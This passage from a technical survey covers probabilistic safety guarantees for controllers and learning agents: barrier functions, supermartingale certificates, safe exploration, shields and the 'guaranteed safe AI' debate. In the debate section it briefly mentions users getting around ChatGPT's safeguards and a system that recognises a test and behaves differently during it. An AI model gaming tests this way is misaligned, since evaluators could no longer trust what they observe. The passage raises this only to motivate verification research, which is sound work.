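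With noise, a reciprocal barrier can require more force than a real motor can supply. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compares one system with and without noise. The system's state x drifts outwards at speed x, and the controller has to keep it below 1. Without noise, the controller needs an inward push of about 1 at the boundary. With noise of strength σ, the reciprocal barrier adds σ²/h to that, where h is the distance to the boundary. (The paper prints 2σ²/h because it leaves out the ½ in the Itô term, but the conclusion is the same.) Even for weak noise, with σ = 0.1, the extra push is 100 when h is 0.0001.

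If the noise still acts at the boundary, no controller with a limited motor can guarantee safety with probability one. A stronger motor reduces the risk quickly. If the controller always pushes away from the boundary at rate m and has unlimited room to retreat, the probability of ever reaching the boundary from a distance h is e^(−2mh/s²). From h = 1 with s = 1, this is 13.5 per cent for a push of 1 and 0.0045 per cent for a push of 5. But in a bounded room with noise everywhere, the robot can't retreat indefinitely. Like the robot on the slope, it will almost surely leave the safe region eventually. A useful guarantee therefore needs a finite horizon or a goal at which the run ends.

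### Supermartingales

Such guarantees usually rest on a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected future value is never higher than its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavourable game is an example. According to Ville's inequality, a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative has at most probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. To see why, suppose a gambler with 1 coin plans to stop on reaching 20. The average final fortune can't exceed 1 coin, so at most one gambler in 20 can reach 20 coins.

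To use this for safety, an engineer looks for a function V of the state that is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state, is at least 20 on the unsafe set, and does not rise on average. The probability that the system ever enters the unsafe set is then at most 5 per cent. Under the constant push described above, e^(−2mh/s²) is such a function up to scale. Its average rate of change is zero and its value on the boundary is 1, so Ville's inequality bounds the risk by e^(−2mh/s²), which here is also the exact risk.

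If V may rise slightly on average, the bound weakens as the time period gets longer. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) restates a result of this kind for systems that move in steps. If h never exceeds 1 and falls by at most c per step on average, the probability of a violation within K steps is at most 1 − h(0) + cK. With h(0) = 0.95 and c = 0.001, the bound is 10 per cent for 50 steps. At 950 steps it reaches 100 per cent and no longer guarantees anything.

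Clark's condition also gives a guarantee of this kind. If h is scaled so that its largest value is 1, a bound by Wang and colleagues implies that the system stays safe until time T with probability at least h(0)e⁻ᵀ. If h(0) = 0.9, this bound is 33 per cent at T = 1 and 0.004 per cent at T = 10. The true probability may be much higher, but the condition alone does not guarantee more than this bound. Wang and colleagues propose a compromise that requires that h not decrease on average. This gives a better bound than Clark's condition and needs less force than the reciprocal barrier.

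Some finite-horizon bounds are close to simulated results. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) considers an unstable two-dimensional system with normally distributed noise and an obstacle. The certificate guarantees safety with probability 0.96 over 50 steps, and 6 of 500 simulated runs (1.2 per cent) hit the obstacle.

A search for a barrier function can fail even when the system is safe. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) identifies cases in which a suitable function must exist. Xue takes the differential equation satisfied by the exact probability of staying safe and relaxes it into inequalities. If the risk is strictly below the permitted limit from every starting state, some polynomial satisfies these inequalities. If the dynamics and the sets are also described by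 polynomials, a search through polynomials of increasing degree will eventually find one, under a standard algebraic assumption.

The result requires a bounded safe region with a smooth boundary and noise that acts in every direction. Many mechanical systems don't meet the last requirement. In the inverted pendulum that Neustroev and colleagues use as a test case, for example, noise disturbs the speed directly but affects the angle only through the speed.

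### Learning a certificate and checking it

Polynomial methods don't apply directly to most systems with a neural policy, so researchers train V as a neural network. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that a learned certificate carries no guarantee until someone verifies it, because the network only approximates a valid one.

Most of this work aims to show that a system reaches a goal before it enters the unsafe set. The conditions are the same as before, except that V must fall on average everywhere outside the goal, or at least until it reaches the unsafe level. Because V is never negative, it can't keep falling forever, so the run has to end, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability that it enters the unsafe set before reaching the goal.

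Neustroev and colleagues were the first to verify such networks for continuous time. Their program trains V on sampled states, then divides the state space into boxes. For each box, it computes bounds on V and on V's average rate of change that hold throughout the box. If the bounds are too loose to show whether V meets the required conditions, the program splits the box and computes new bounds for each part. Both test systems were two-dimensional, and one verification pass took 15 to 21 seconds on average.

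High probabilities are harder to certify because V has to be steeper. A guarantee of 99.9999 per cent requires V to rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones. Verifiers that check a grid of points rely on a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast V can change between those points, so a steep V needs a very fine grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8, and compute tighter Lipschitz constants.

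With two improvements, the program certified a guarantee of 99.9999 per cent in 39 of 40 runs on four two-dimensional tasks, taking under three minutes on average. Without them, it could certify no more than 80 per cent on the pendulum task. In four dimensions, the improved program certified 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes, but only in 5 of 10 runs. These guarantees apply to systems that move in steps, with known dynamics and bounded noise, so they exclude normally distributed noise unless the modeller cuts off its tails.

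In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) build the box limits into training, so the certificate is valid once the training error reaches zero. They tested the method on continuous-time systems whose noise grows in proportion to the state, and required a 95 per cent probability of success.

| Dimensions | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
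| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

They also trained a controller and certificate together for a three-dimensional model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which took almost 23 hours.

For ten dimensions, Kong and colleagues check a million randomly sampled states instead of boxes, which takes about 94 seconds. The resulting success probability is higher, at 99.9994 per cent, but the claim is weaker because that figure is valid only if the certificate's conditions hold everywhere. The check establishes, with very high confidence, that they hold outside a region containing at most 0.013 per cent of the sampling probability. Nobody knows where that region is, and it could lie on a path that the system often takes.

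Reinforcement learning may make candidate certificates easier to find. Many learning algorithms already estimate a value function, which gives a policy's expected total reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, subtracting this function from its largest possible value gives a supermartingale certificate. The theorem assumes that the policy meets its specification almost surely, so someone still has to check the resulting certificate. The experiments used only finite grid worlds, in which the value function could be computed directly.

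### Monitoring a certificate in use

All these certificates depend on the model of the drift and the noise. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests during operation whether a certificate still holds. In the paper's example, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance with probability 0.25. Its distance to the target therefore falls by 0.005 per step on average, which certifies that it will almost surely arrive. But the model leaves out a hill on which the robot slips more often.

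The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction λ of its wealth on a slip before each step. A slip multiplies its wealth by 1 + 0.75λ, and a forward step multiplies it by 1 − 0.25λ. If the robot slips with probability 0.25, the bets are fair and the monitor's wealth is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that its wealth reaches 100 is then at most 1 per cent, however long it runs, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of raising a false one.

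An alarm is evidence that the certificate has failed, but the robot may still be able to do its task. If the hill raises the probability of a slip to 0.35 at its steepest point, the robot advances by 0.003 per step on average there. This is less than the 0.005 the certificate requires, so the certificate fails, but the robot still almost surely reaches the target.

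## Worlds whose dynamics are only estimated

In the examples so far, the designer knew the transition probabilities, or at least which transitions were possible. If the designer has to learn them from data, the estimates may be wrong because they come from finitely many trials. Collecting the data can also be dangerous, since measuring how often the robot slips in cell 1 requires putting it next to the pit.

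### Extending a known safe set

Algorithms for safe exploration start from a few states the designer knows to be safe and gradually add others. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, but not which states are dangerous. Each state has a safety value that must stay at or above a threshold, and the agent can take noisy measurements of this value only in states it visits.

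To judge a state before visiting it, the agent needs some link between neighbouring states. Turchetta and colleagues assume a Lipschitz constant L, so the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance. They also assume that the value is smooth enough for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that turns the measurements into a confidence interval for every state. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats three steps:

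1. Classify a state as safe if some state already in the safe set has a value so high that, even after subtracting L times the distance between the two, the result meets the threshold. The calculation uses the lower end of the confidence interval.
2. Of these states, keep those that the agent can reach in one move from the current set and from which it can return through safe states.
3. Among the states whose measurement might enlarge the set, visit the most uncertain one, measure it and update the intervals.

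Suppose the threshold on the strip is 0, L is 1 per cell, and the value in cell 3 is at least 1.5. Cells 2 and 4 then have values of at least 0.5, so the robot may enter them. The lower bound for cell 1 is only −0.5, so the robot has to measure cell 2 before it can decide whether to enter cell 1. The return condition in step 2 keeps a robot out of places such as a crater with a harmless floor but walls too steep to climb.

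Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds every state it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. But if L is too low, the proof doesn't apply. If the value can really change by 2 per cell, cell 2 may have a value of −0.5, and the algorithm still sends the robot there because the danger can't be detected from the measurements in cell 3.

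In a test on a terrain model of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, SafeMDP guided a simulated rover that could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. The rover attempted no unsafe moves and explored more than 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach. A version without the return condition soon got stuck, and one without the safety condition crossed the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe move.

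The rover did not have the theorem's guarantee, though. The width of the confidence intervals depends on a factor β. For 100 measurements and δ = 0.05, the theorem's β is about 130,000 times a measure of how much the data can reveal. Turchetta and colleagues used β = 2, so each interval extends 1.4 standard deviations in either direction. They explain that they chose this value to aim for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run, because a joint guarantee makes the rover very cautious. They also classified states from the intervals alone, without the Lipschitz constant.

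### When a step goes astray

In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that doesn't know in advance where its actions lead. They call a state safe if the agent can certainly return from it to the starting set. Each action still has one fixed outcome in each state, and similar actions in nearby states have nearby outcomes. The method bounds how much these outcomes can differ, using one Lipschitz constant for states and another for actions.

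One observed move therefore limits the outcomes of many others. On a continuous strip, suppose the robot steps left from position 3 and lands at 2. If the constant for states is 1, the same step from 2.5 must land within 0.5 of 2, so between 1.5 and 2.5. If that whole stretch is already in the safe set, the step is safe, and the algorithm can add 2.5 to the set. Each further observation gives another range, and the outcome must lie in all of them.

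The argument uses no statistics, so the guarantee holds with certainty if the constant is high enough. Too high a constant only widens the ranges and slows exploration, but too low a constant invalidates the guarantee. For example, if the true value is 2, the step from 2.5 could land anywhere between 1 and 3. In one of the two simulated environments, the robot jumps on hills that grow steeper without limit, so no single constant is valid everywhere. Bıyık and colleagues used 1.4, which by their formula for the hills is valid up to about 7.5 units from the centre, and their simulation sampled positions up to 6.9.

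A single random slip can break this method. Suppose the robot steps left from 3.0 and lands at 2.0, but slips on a step left from 3.1 and lands at 1.1. With a constant of 1, a step left from 3.05 would have to land within 0.05 of both 2.0 and 1.1. No point meets both conditions, so the set of possible outcomes is empty. The rule accepts an action if all its possible outcomes are safe, which is trivially true of an empty set, so the algorithm would classify the step as safe. Bıyık and colleagues restrict the method to deterministic environments. They write that it would lose its deterministic guarantee if it were extended to random ones or if it learned the constants during the run.

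Slips also undermine SafeMDP, because they can carry the robot from a safe cell into one that the algorithm has not yet classified, and a return path on the map may not bring it back. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that general MDPs are not deterministic, and say that they represent uncertainty about the environment through the unknown safety value. This works for fixed properties, such as the height of a rock, which the robot can measure repeatedly. But slips are random at every step, and measurement can at best reveal how likely they are.

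### No slips in 1,000 trials

Suppose engineers build a copy of the strip with a padded pit, and the robot stays in cell 1 for 1,000 steps without slipping. The observed slip frequency is 0, and a shield that uses this as the true probability lets the robot stay in cell 1 forever.

A robot that slips with probability 0.001 per step still has a 37 per cent chance of passing this test, as in the earlier ice example. The engineers' 95 per cent upper bound is the slip probability e at which a robot would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. Solving (1 − e)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives e ≈ 0.003.

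At that rate, a robot that stays in cell 1 for another 1,000 steps falls with probability 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This matches the confidence level because the test and the mission are the same length. The robot may never slip, but the test can't rule out a risk this high. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 1 per cent, the engineers would need about 298,000 clean trials.

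Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A million miles without a failure supports that bound with 63 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is three failures in a million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the inference may fail if conditions change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

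Clean trials also can't show that a slip is impossible, and if the designer can't rule out slips in any cell, the classical shield marks every cell, as it did on the slope. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on robust shields, describe a common workaround: assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. With their 95 per cent interval, 1,000 clean trials show that "stay" works with probability above 0.996, so a slip has probability below 0.004. If the assumed minimum is 0.01, this rules out slips. If it is 0.001, the engineers need about 3,700 clean trials to rule them out. The data can't confirm the assumed minimum, and if real slips are rarer than that, the shield may wrongly treat them as impossible.

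### Shields for the worst plausible model

A robust MDP replaces each transition probability with a set of possible values, such as the range from 0 to 0.003. An adversary picks the values from these sets, and a guarantee must hold whatever it picks. If every set contains a single value, the model is an ordinary MDP.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a shield for an unknown MDP in two steps:

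1. Sample every action in every state and compute an interval for each transition probability, so that with a chosen confidence all the intervals contain the true values.
2. Build a shield with a violation budget for the resulting robust MDP. The expected next budget must still be at most the current one, but the shield now calculates it with the worst probabilities in the intervals.

Because all the intervals must be correct at the same time, each one must be wider than it would be alone. With six cells and three actions, the strip has up to 108 transitions. For 95 per cent confidence in all of them, each interval may have an error probability of only 0.05/108. After 1,000 trials without a slip, the upper bound on the probability of a slip is then about 0.008 instead of 0.003.

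In the earlier budget example, the agent had a risk budget of 0.05 and could twice take an action that failed with probability 0.02. Suppose 0.02 is only an estimate, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.03. The robust shield uses 0.03, so after one such action the remaining budget is 0.02/0.97, or about 0.021, and the shield blocks a second. A shield that uses the estimate of 0.02 permits both actions. If the true probability is 0.03, the total risk of taking both is about 0.059, which exceeds the budget.

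The guarantee contains two probabilities. If the violation limit is 1 per cent and the confidence is 95 per cent, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the data produce a shield under which every permitted policy has a risk of at most 1 per cent. Otherwise, the shield may permit too much risk on every run. The chance of this is at most 5 per cent, but it applies once, to the data set, and does not average out over later runs.

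Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran experiments on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, drawing between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. A shield built on point estimates (the observed frequencies) often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, although the agent earned high rewards. The robust shields met the required level whenever the method could build them. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet that level in the worst case. As samples increased, the agent's rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield that used the true probabilities.

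These results are better evidence against point estimates than for robust shields. Each safety figure comes from 15 test episodes in each of three training runs. Even if all 45 episodes pass without a violation, the lower bound on the safety rate is only about 94 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Confidence in the robust shields therefore rests mainly on the proof. The method also needs a simulator in which the agent can safely try every action in every state, including the states next to the pit.

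### Learning the probabilities on the job

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do without such a simulator. Their agent always starts in the same state and knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. It collects data as it learns its task, and the program recalculates the shield from this data every 1,000 episodes. The shield normally permits an action if the risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5 per cent. Like the other per-action shields, it would not limit the risk of a whole run even with perfect data.

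Without a simulator, a cautious shield can prevent the agent from learning. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the higher figure and blocks the action, so the agent can't collect the data that might show its risk to be 10 per cent. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and permits the action. By default, Brorholt and colleagues use a robust shield but let the agent bypass it in 5 per cent of steps, when it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. This helps the agent learn, but the shield then can't guarantee safety during training.

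Robust shields didn't always lead to safer policies. In one task, an aircraft had to avoid another plane, and the agent found an imperfect route early. Because it used this route often, the intervals there became narrow, while those for unexplored alternatives stayed wide. The robust shield then rated the familiar route as safer and kept the agent on it, even though better routes may have existed. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes.

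The horizon also matters. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a dangerous but more rewarding one, each 100 steps long. In the gravity task, it collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well. The table gives the final policy's average reward and the share of unsafe episodes.

| Shield's horizon | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 9.57; 40.1% | 24.61; 47.1% |
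| 50 steps | 9.57; 40.1% | 19.36; 13.2% |
| 75 steps | 9.57; 40.1% | 13.55; 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12; 0.0% | 8.27; 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12; 0.0% | 1.24; 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a shield with a horizon of 75 steps was no safer than one with a horizon of 6. In the gravity task, a shield that used the true probabilities gave a reward of 19.86, and 4.5 per cent of episodes were unsafe. The learned shield with a horizon of 100 steps gave a similar risk but less than half the reward. Its intervals come from a method without a statistical guarantee. When Brorholt and colleagues used intervals that have one, the risk fell to 0.0 per cent, but the average reward was −2.56.

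### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Researchers disagree about whether such guarantees can extend to advanced AI. Dalrymple and colleagues call their combination of world model, specification and verifier "guaranteed safe AI". Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. If feasible, the model should overapproximate these effects, allowing for at least everything that could really happen. A robust MDP does this on a small scale if its intervals contain the true probabilities.

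Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument for this approach is that tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compare the situation with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later helped bring the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

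Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that no engineered system has a proof about its behaviour in the physical world. If such proofs were practical, Dickson argues, people would already have produced some for their commercial value. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but the proof covered errors in the program, not the landing itself or a faulty transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of a Mars mission to software, so even perfect verification of the program would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

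Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. To judge whether a chatbot's answer could spread misinformation, the modeller would also need to know who will use it and how.

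The third objection is that even a perfect physical model needs a starting state, and measuring one may be harder than building the model. Dickson points to a Google project that took several years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote one of the papers that Dickson criticises, replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. A proof also doesn't have to simulate every future state. Omohundro's example is a mass on a frictionless spring. Its total energy is constant, so anyone who knows an upper limit on that energy can bound how far the mass will travel without calculating its path. This also partly answers the objection about initial data, because the proof needs only an upper limit on the energy.

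The example assumes there is no noise. If random kicks act on the mass and nothing slows it down, its average energy grows steadily, and no fixed bound on its movement holds forever. With friction, the energy may settle around a constant average, but under Brownian noise an occasional large swing can still occur. If the engineer knows the strength of the noise, they can then bound the probability of such a swing over a given time.

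Omohundro's other example is bridges. Engineers rely on established design rules and know the conditions in which they apply, and a program could prove that a new design follows those rules. This is a realistic use of formal proof, but engineers still need experiments and experience to show that the rules keep bridges standing. A commenter on Dickson's post similarly argues that proving a DNA synthesiser can't produce pathogens on a given list doesn't require simulating the human body. Such a proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

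In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that anyone who relies on a world model must still show that it matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on identifying threats directly. He supports formal methods as one part of AI safety, but objects to the claim that they could settle questions such as whether a strand of DNA is harmful, when so much of the biology is unknown.

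Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that guarantees apply to a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. For example, it can specify that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its value. If the model allows for every temperature that could really occur, a safety proof based on it also holds in reality. Ammann also argues that such a model can use ranges instead of complete initial data.

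Ammann argues that a proof can offer something between perfect certainty and a rough estimate, such as a guarantee that the probability of a failure is at most 1 per cent. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, likewise points out that guaranteed safe AI does not require a failure rate of zero. This answers Dickson's charge that its supporters promise one, but they still have to justify the probabilities used to calculate the bound.

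Critics doubt that anyone can build a suitable model for an open environment. In one comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. In another, a critic asks how anyone would construct one for human psychology, to prove that an AI won't exploit it. These objections are harder to answer than the complaint that all models are imperfect. A model that allows people to respond to a message in any way would certainly contain the truth, but almost nothing could be proved from it. The slippery Pacman experiment had the same problem on a small scale when the intervals were too wide for any shield to meet the limit. More samples solved it there, but nobody in this exchange shows how to do the same for human psychology.

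Ammann also relies on protection during operation, where a monitor can compare incoming data with the model and switch to a backup controller if they disagree. The critic who dismissed useful overapproximations likes this idea but goes too far in saying it would be pointless if the guarantee were real, since a guarantee relative to a model still leaves a reason to test the model. More seriously, the monitor may react too late. In cell 1, the first slip that could reveal an error in the model also puts the robot in the pit.

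Ammann also proposes verifying an AI system only for a short period and then checking it again. This doesn't necessarily limit the total risk, just as limiting the risk of each action doesn't. Ammann's better suggestion is to check that a simpler backup controller can always bring the system back to safety. This works if the backup is reliable indefinitely. On the slope, where even the best controller eventually fails, a backup would only delay failure.

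### The UK programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest project in these sources that puts the proposal into practice. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, and aimed to use frontier AI in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would build support for letting powerful AI act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

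The plan has changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because frontier models had improved faster than expected. Dalrymple thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went to software tools for modelling and proof instead. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

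The programme also cancelled a planned second round of physical applications and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists total backing of £59 million, including £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Existing projects on physical applications continue to their scheduled end, and a few may receive extensions. One team is modelling pharmaceutical supply chains, drawing partly on interviews with more than 80 people in the industry.

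ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the need for quick results, not a failure to model physical systems, so the change doesn't prove Dickson right. But the programme will provide less evidence on the question Dickson raised. In software, engineers have the complete code and can derive much of the model from it, while for a power grid or a supply chain they have to estimate important parts of the model from observations.

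Better AI helps more with proofs than with missing observations. It can write proofs faster, search for certificates and suggest models that people have overlooked. But if the only evidence is 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the slip probability is still 0.003, no matter how capable the AI analysing them is. To lower it, the engineers need more trials or an assumption they can justify on other grounds.

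According to Ammann, the programme's theoretical work is meant to combine deterministic, random and nondeterministic behaviour in one modelling language, and to cover cases in which the probabilities themselves are unknown. Specifications could then include an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

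## Agents that cannot see the whole state

A robot with an exact map and wheels that never slip can still fall into the pit if it can't tell where it is. Suppose its sensor on the original strip gives the same reading in cells 1 and 2 but identifies every other cell. If the robot starts up and gets the shared reading, the rule "never step left from cell 1" is still correct, but the robot can't apply it because it can't tell which of the two cells it is in.

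To repair this, we keep a set of every cell the robot could be in, given its readings and moves so far, and forbid a left step whenever that set contains cell 1. The set starts as {1, 2}, so the robot may only stay or go right. A step right changes the set to {2, 3}, which makes a left step safe again. The new reading also shows which of the two cells the robot is in, and from there it can track its position by counting its moves.

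When an action can have several outcomes, the shield replaces each state in the set with every state the action could lead to, then removes those that don't fit the new reading. If the model includes every possible transition and reading, the true state is always in the set. The designer can therefore run the marking procedure for classical shields on sets instead of single states, starting with every set that contains an unsafe state. The guarantee again covers every possible run over an infinite horizon.

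A set can be unsafe even if every state in it is safe. Suppose the strip had only cells 1 and 2, with a pit at each end, and the robot had to move at every step. If the robot knows its position, it can step back and forth forever. If it doesn't, it has to guess, and when both cells are equally likely, it falls with probability 0.5.

### Sets and beliefs

A belief gives the probability of each state given the history, so it contains more information than the set of possible states. Suppose a warning light comes on with probability 0.9 in cell 1 and 0.2 in cell 2. A robot is equally likely to be in either cell, stays where it is, and sees the light stay off three times. Each time, the odds shift towards cell 2 by a factor of 0.8/0.1, or 8, so the probability of cell 1 falls from 1/2 to 1/9, then 1/65, then 1/513. The set of possible states is still {1, 2}, because the light can stay off in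 cell 1.

If the designer accepts no risk, a left step is forbidden at a probability of 1/513 just as it is at 1/2. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use this fact for agents that must reach a goal with probability 1 and enter a bad state with probability 0. If two beliefs give nonzero probability to the same states, a policy that meets these requirements exists for both beliefs or for neither.

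### What an algorithm can decide

A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, which is 63 for the strip. An algorithm can treat each set as one state of an ordinary MDP and solve that MDP. This always gives an answer, but it can take exponential time, since 37 states allow about 137 billion sets. Because the problem is EXPTIME-complete, every algorithm takes exponential time on some inputs.

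Many inputs are easier than the worst case. Junges and colleagues search for simple policies that lead to sets already known to be safe, instead of listing the sets. Their method handles POMDPs with billions of sets. It may miss some safe sets, in which case the shield is stricter than necessary but still safe.

*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy succeeds with more than a given probability over an infinite horizon. The same question about avoiding bad states is also undecidable, as are approximate versions of both questions.

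The proof adapts an older result about probabilistic finite automata. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024) describes such an automaton as an algorithm with finite memory that reads a sequence of symbols and can flip coins. No algorithm can decide, for every automaton and threshold, whether some sequence is accepted with probability above the threshold. This decision problem is a planning problem for an agent whose sensor always gives the same reading. The symbols are the agent's actions, and because it learns nothing from its sensor, its plan is a fixed sequence of actions.

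The difficulty is that there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Suppose an action moves the robot from cell 5 to cell 4 with probability 0.5 and otherwise has no effect. Without readings, the probability that the robot is still in cell 5 is 1/2 after one action, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three. The set of possible cells stays at {4, 5}, but the belief never repeats, so the number of actions taken, however large, can be recovered from it. In outline, undecidability proofs use beliefs as unlimited memory to encode the run of an arbitrary computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

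For a safety property, an algorithm can still show that no policy is safe enough. It computes the best achievable probability of staying safe for 1 step, 2 steps, 3 steps and so on. This probability never rises as steps are added, so if it drops below the required level, no policy can meet that level. But if it stays above that level, no finite number of steps shows that it always will. For reaching a goal, by contrast, a search will eventually find a good enough plan if one exists but may run forever if there is none, according to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011).

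A fixed finite horizon makes the question decidable because there are only finitely many histories, so an algorithm can compare all the deterministic policies. However, *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* lists threshold questions as undecidable even for policies with finite memory. It also shows that the set method fails for some requirements other than safety. For example, if the agent may visit bad states, but almost surely only finitely often, a policy may have to remember more than the current set. Whether there is a policy that meets this requirement is undecidable with unlimited memory and EXPTIME-complete with finite memory.

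### Shields for learning agents

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines set-based shields with deep reinforcement learning. Like classical shields, these need only a list of the possible transitions and readings, without probabilities. They are meant to prevent violations and also to keep agents out of dead ends, from which they can no longer reach their goal. A transition missing from the list can invalidate either guarantee. If the shield only has to prevent violations, the list may include transitions that never happen, since these only make the shield more cautious. To rule out dead ends, the list has to be exact, because the only listed route to the goal might otherwise depend on a transition that never happens.

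The experiments used six grid worlds with 37 to 5,976 states, and each shield took between 2 seconds and 3 minutes to compute. In the smallest world, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each step takes it. Its sensor reports only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or neither. In others, it must ration fuel using a noisy gauge, or escape a faster robot that it can see only at close range.

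The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six worlds, for REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof, because the simulated worlds match the model exactly. The last two rows test whether an agent still needs its shield after training. In both, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. An agent that has never taken a blocked action has never received the penalty for it, so if the shield is removed suddenly, the agent still has to learn what to avoid. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield applied fell over time, which exposed the agent to a few penalties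 at a time. Five violations in 5,000 episodes is a low rate, but no theorem limits the rate once the shield is gone.

Shields also helped agents learn. In the maze, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. Giving the agent the set of possible states as an extra input helped less and did not prevent violations. In one test, an unshielded agent received its reading, this set and the list of actions the shield would permit. It still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the reading.

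In the escape task, the shield made little difference to learning because it rarely blocked a move, and even with the shield, random moves reached the exit in only 8 per cent of episodes. In the fuel task, the shield sent the agent back to recharge whenever it might run out of fuel. With a limit of about 13 steps per episode, an unshielded agent earned more by taking that risk.

### Splitting a large world

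*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the exponential computation by dividing the world into regions and building a shield for each. Each region's model also includes the states just across its border, so its shield can block a step into a trap on the other side. If the agent could be in several regions, it may take only actions that the shields for all of those regions permit. The paper proves that such an agent never enters a bad state, and no violations occurred in its experiments.

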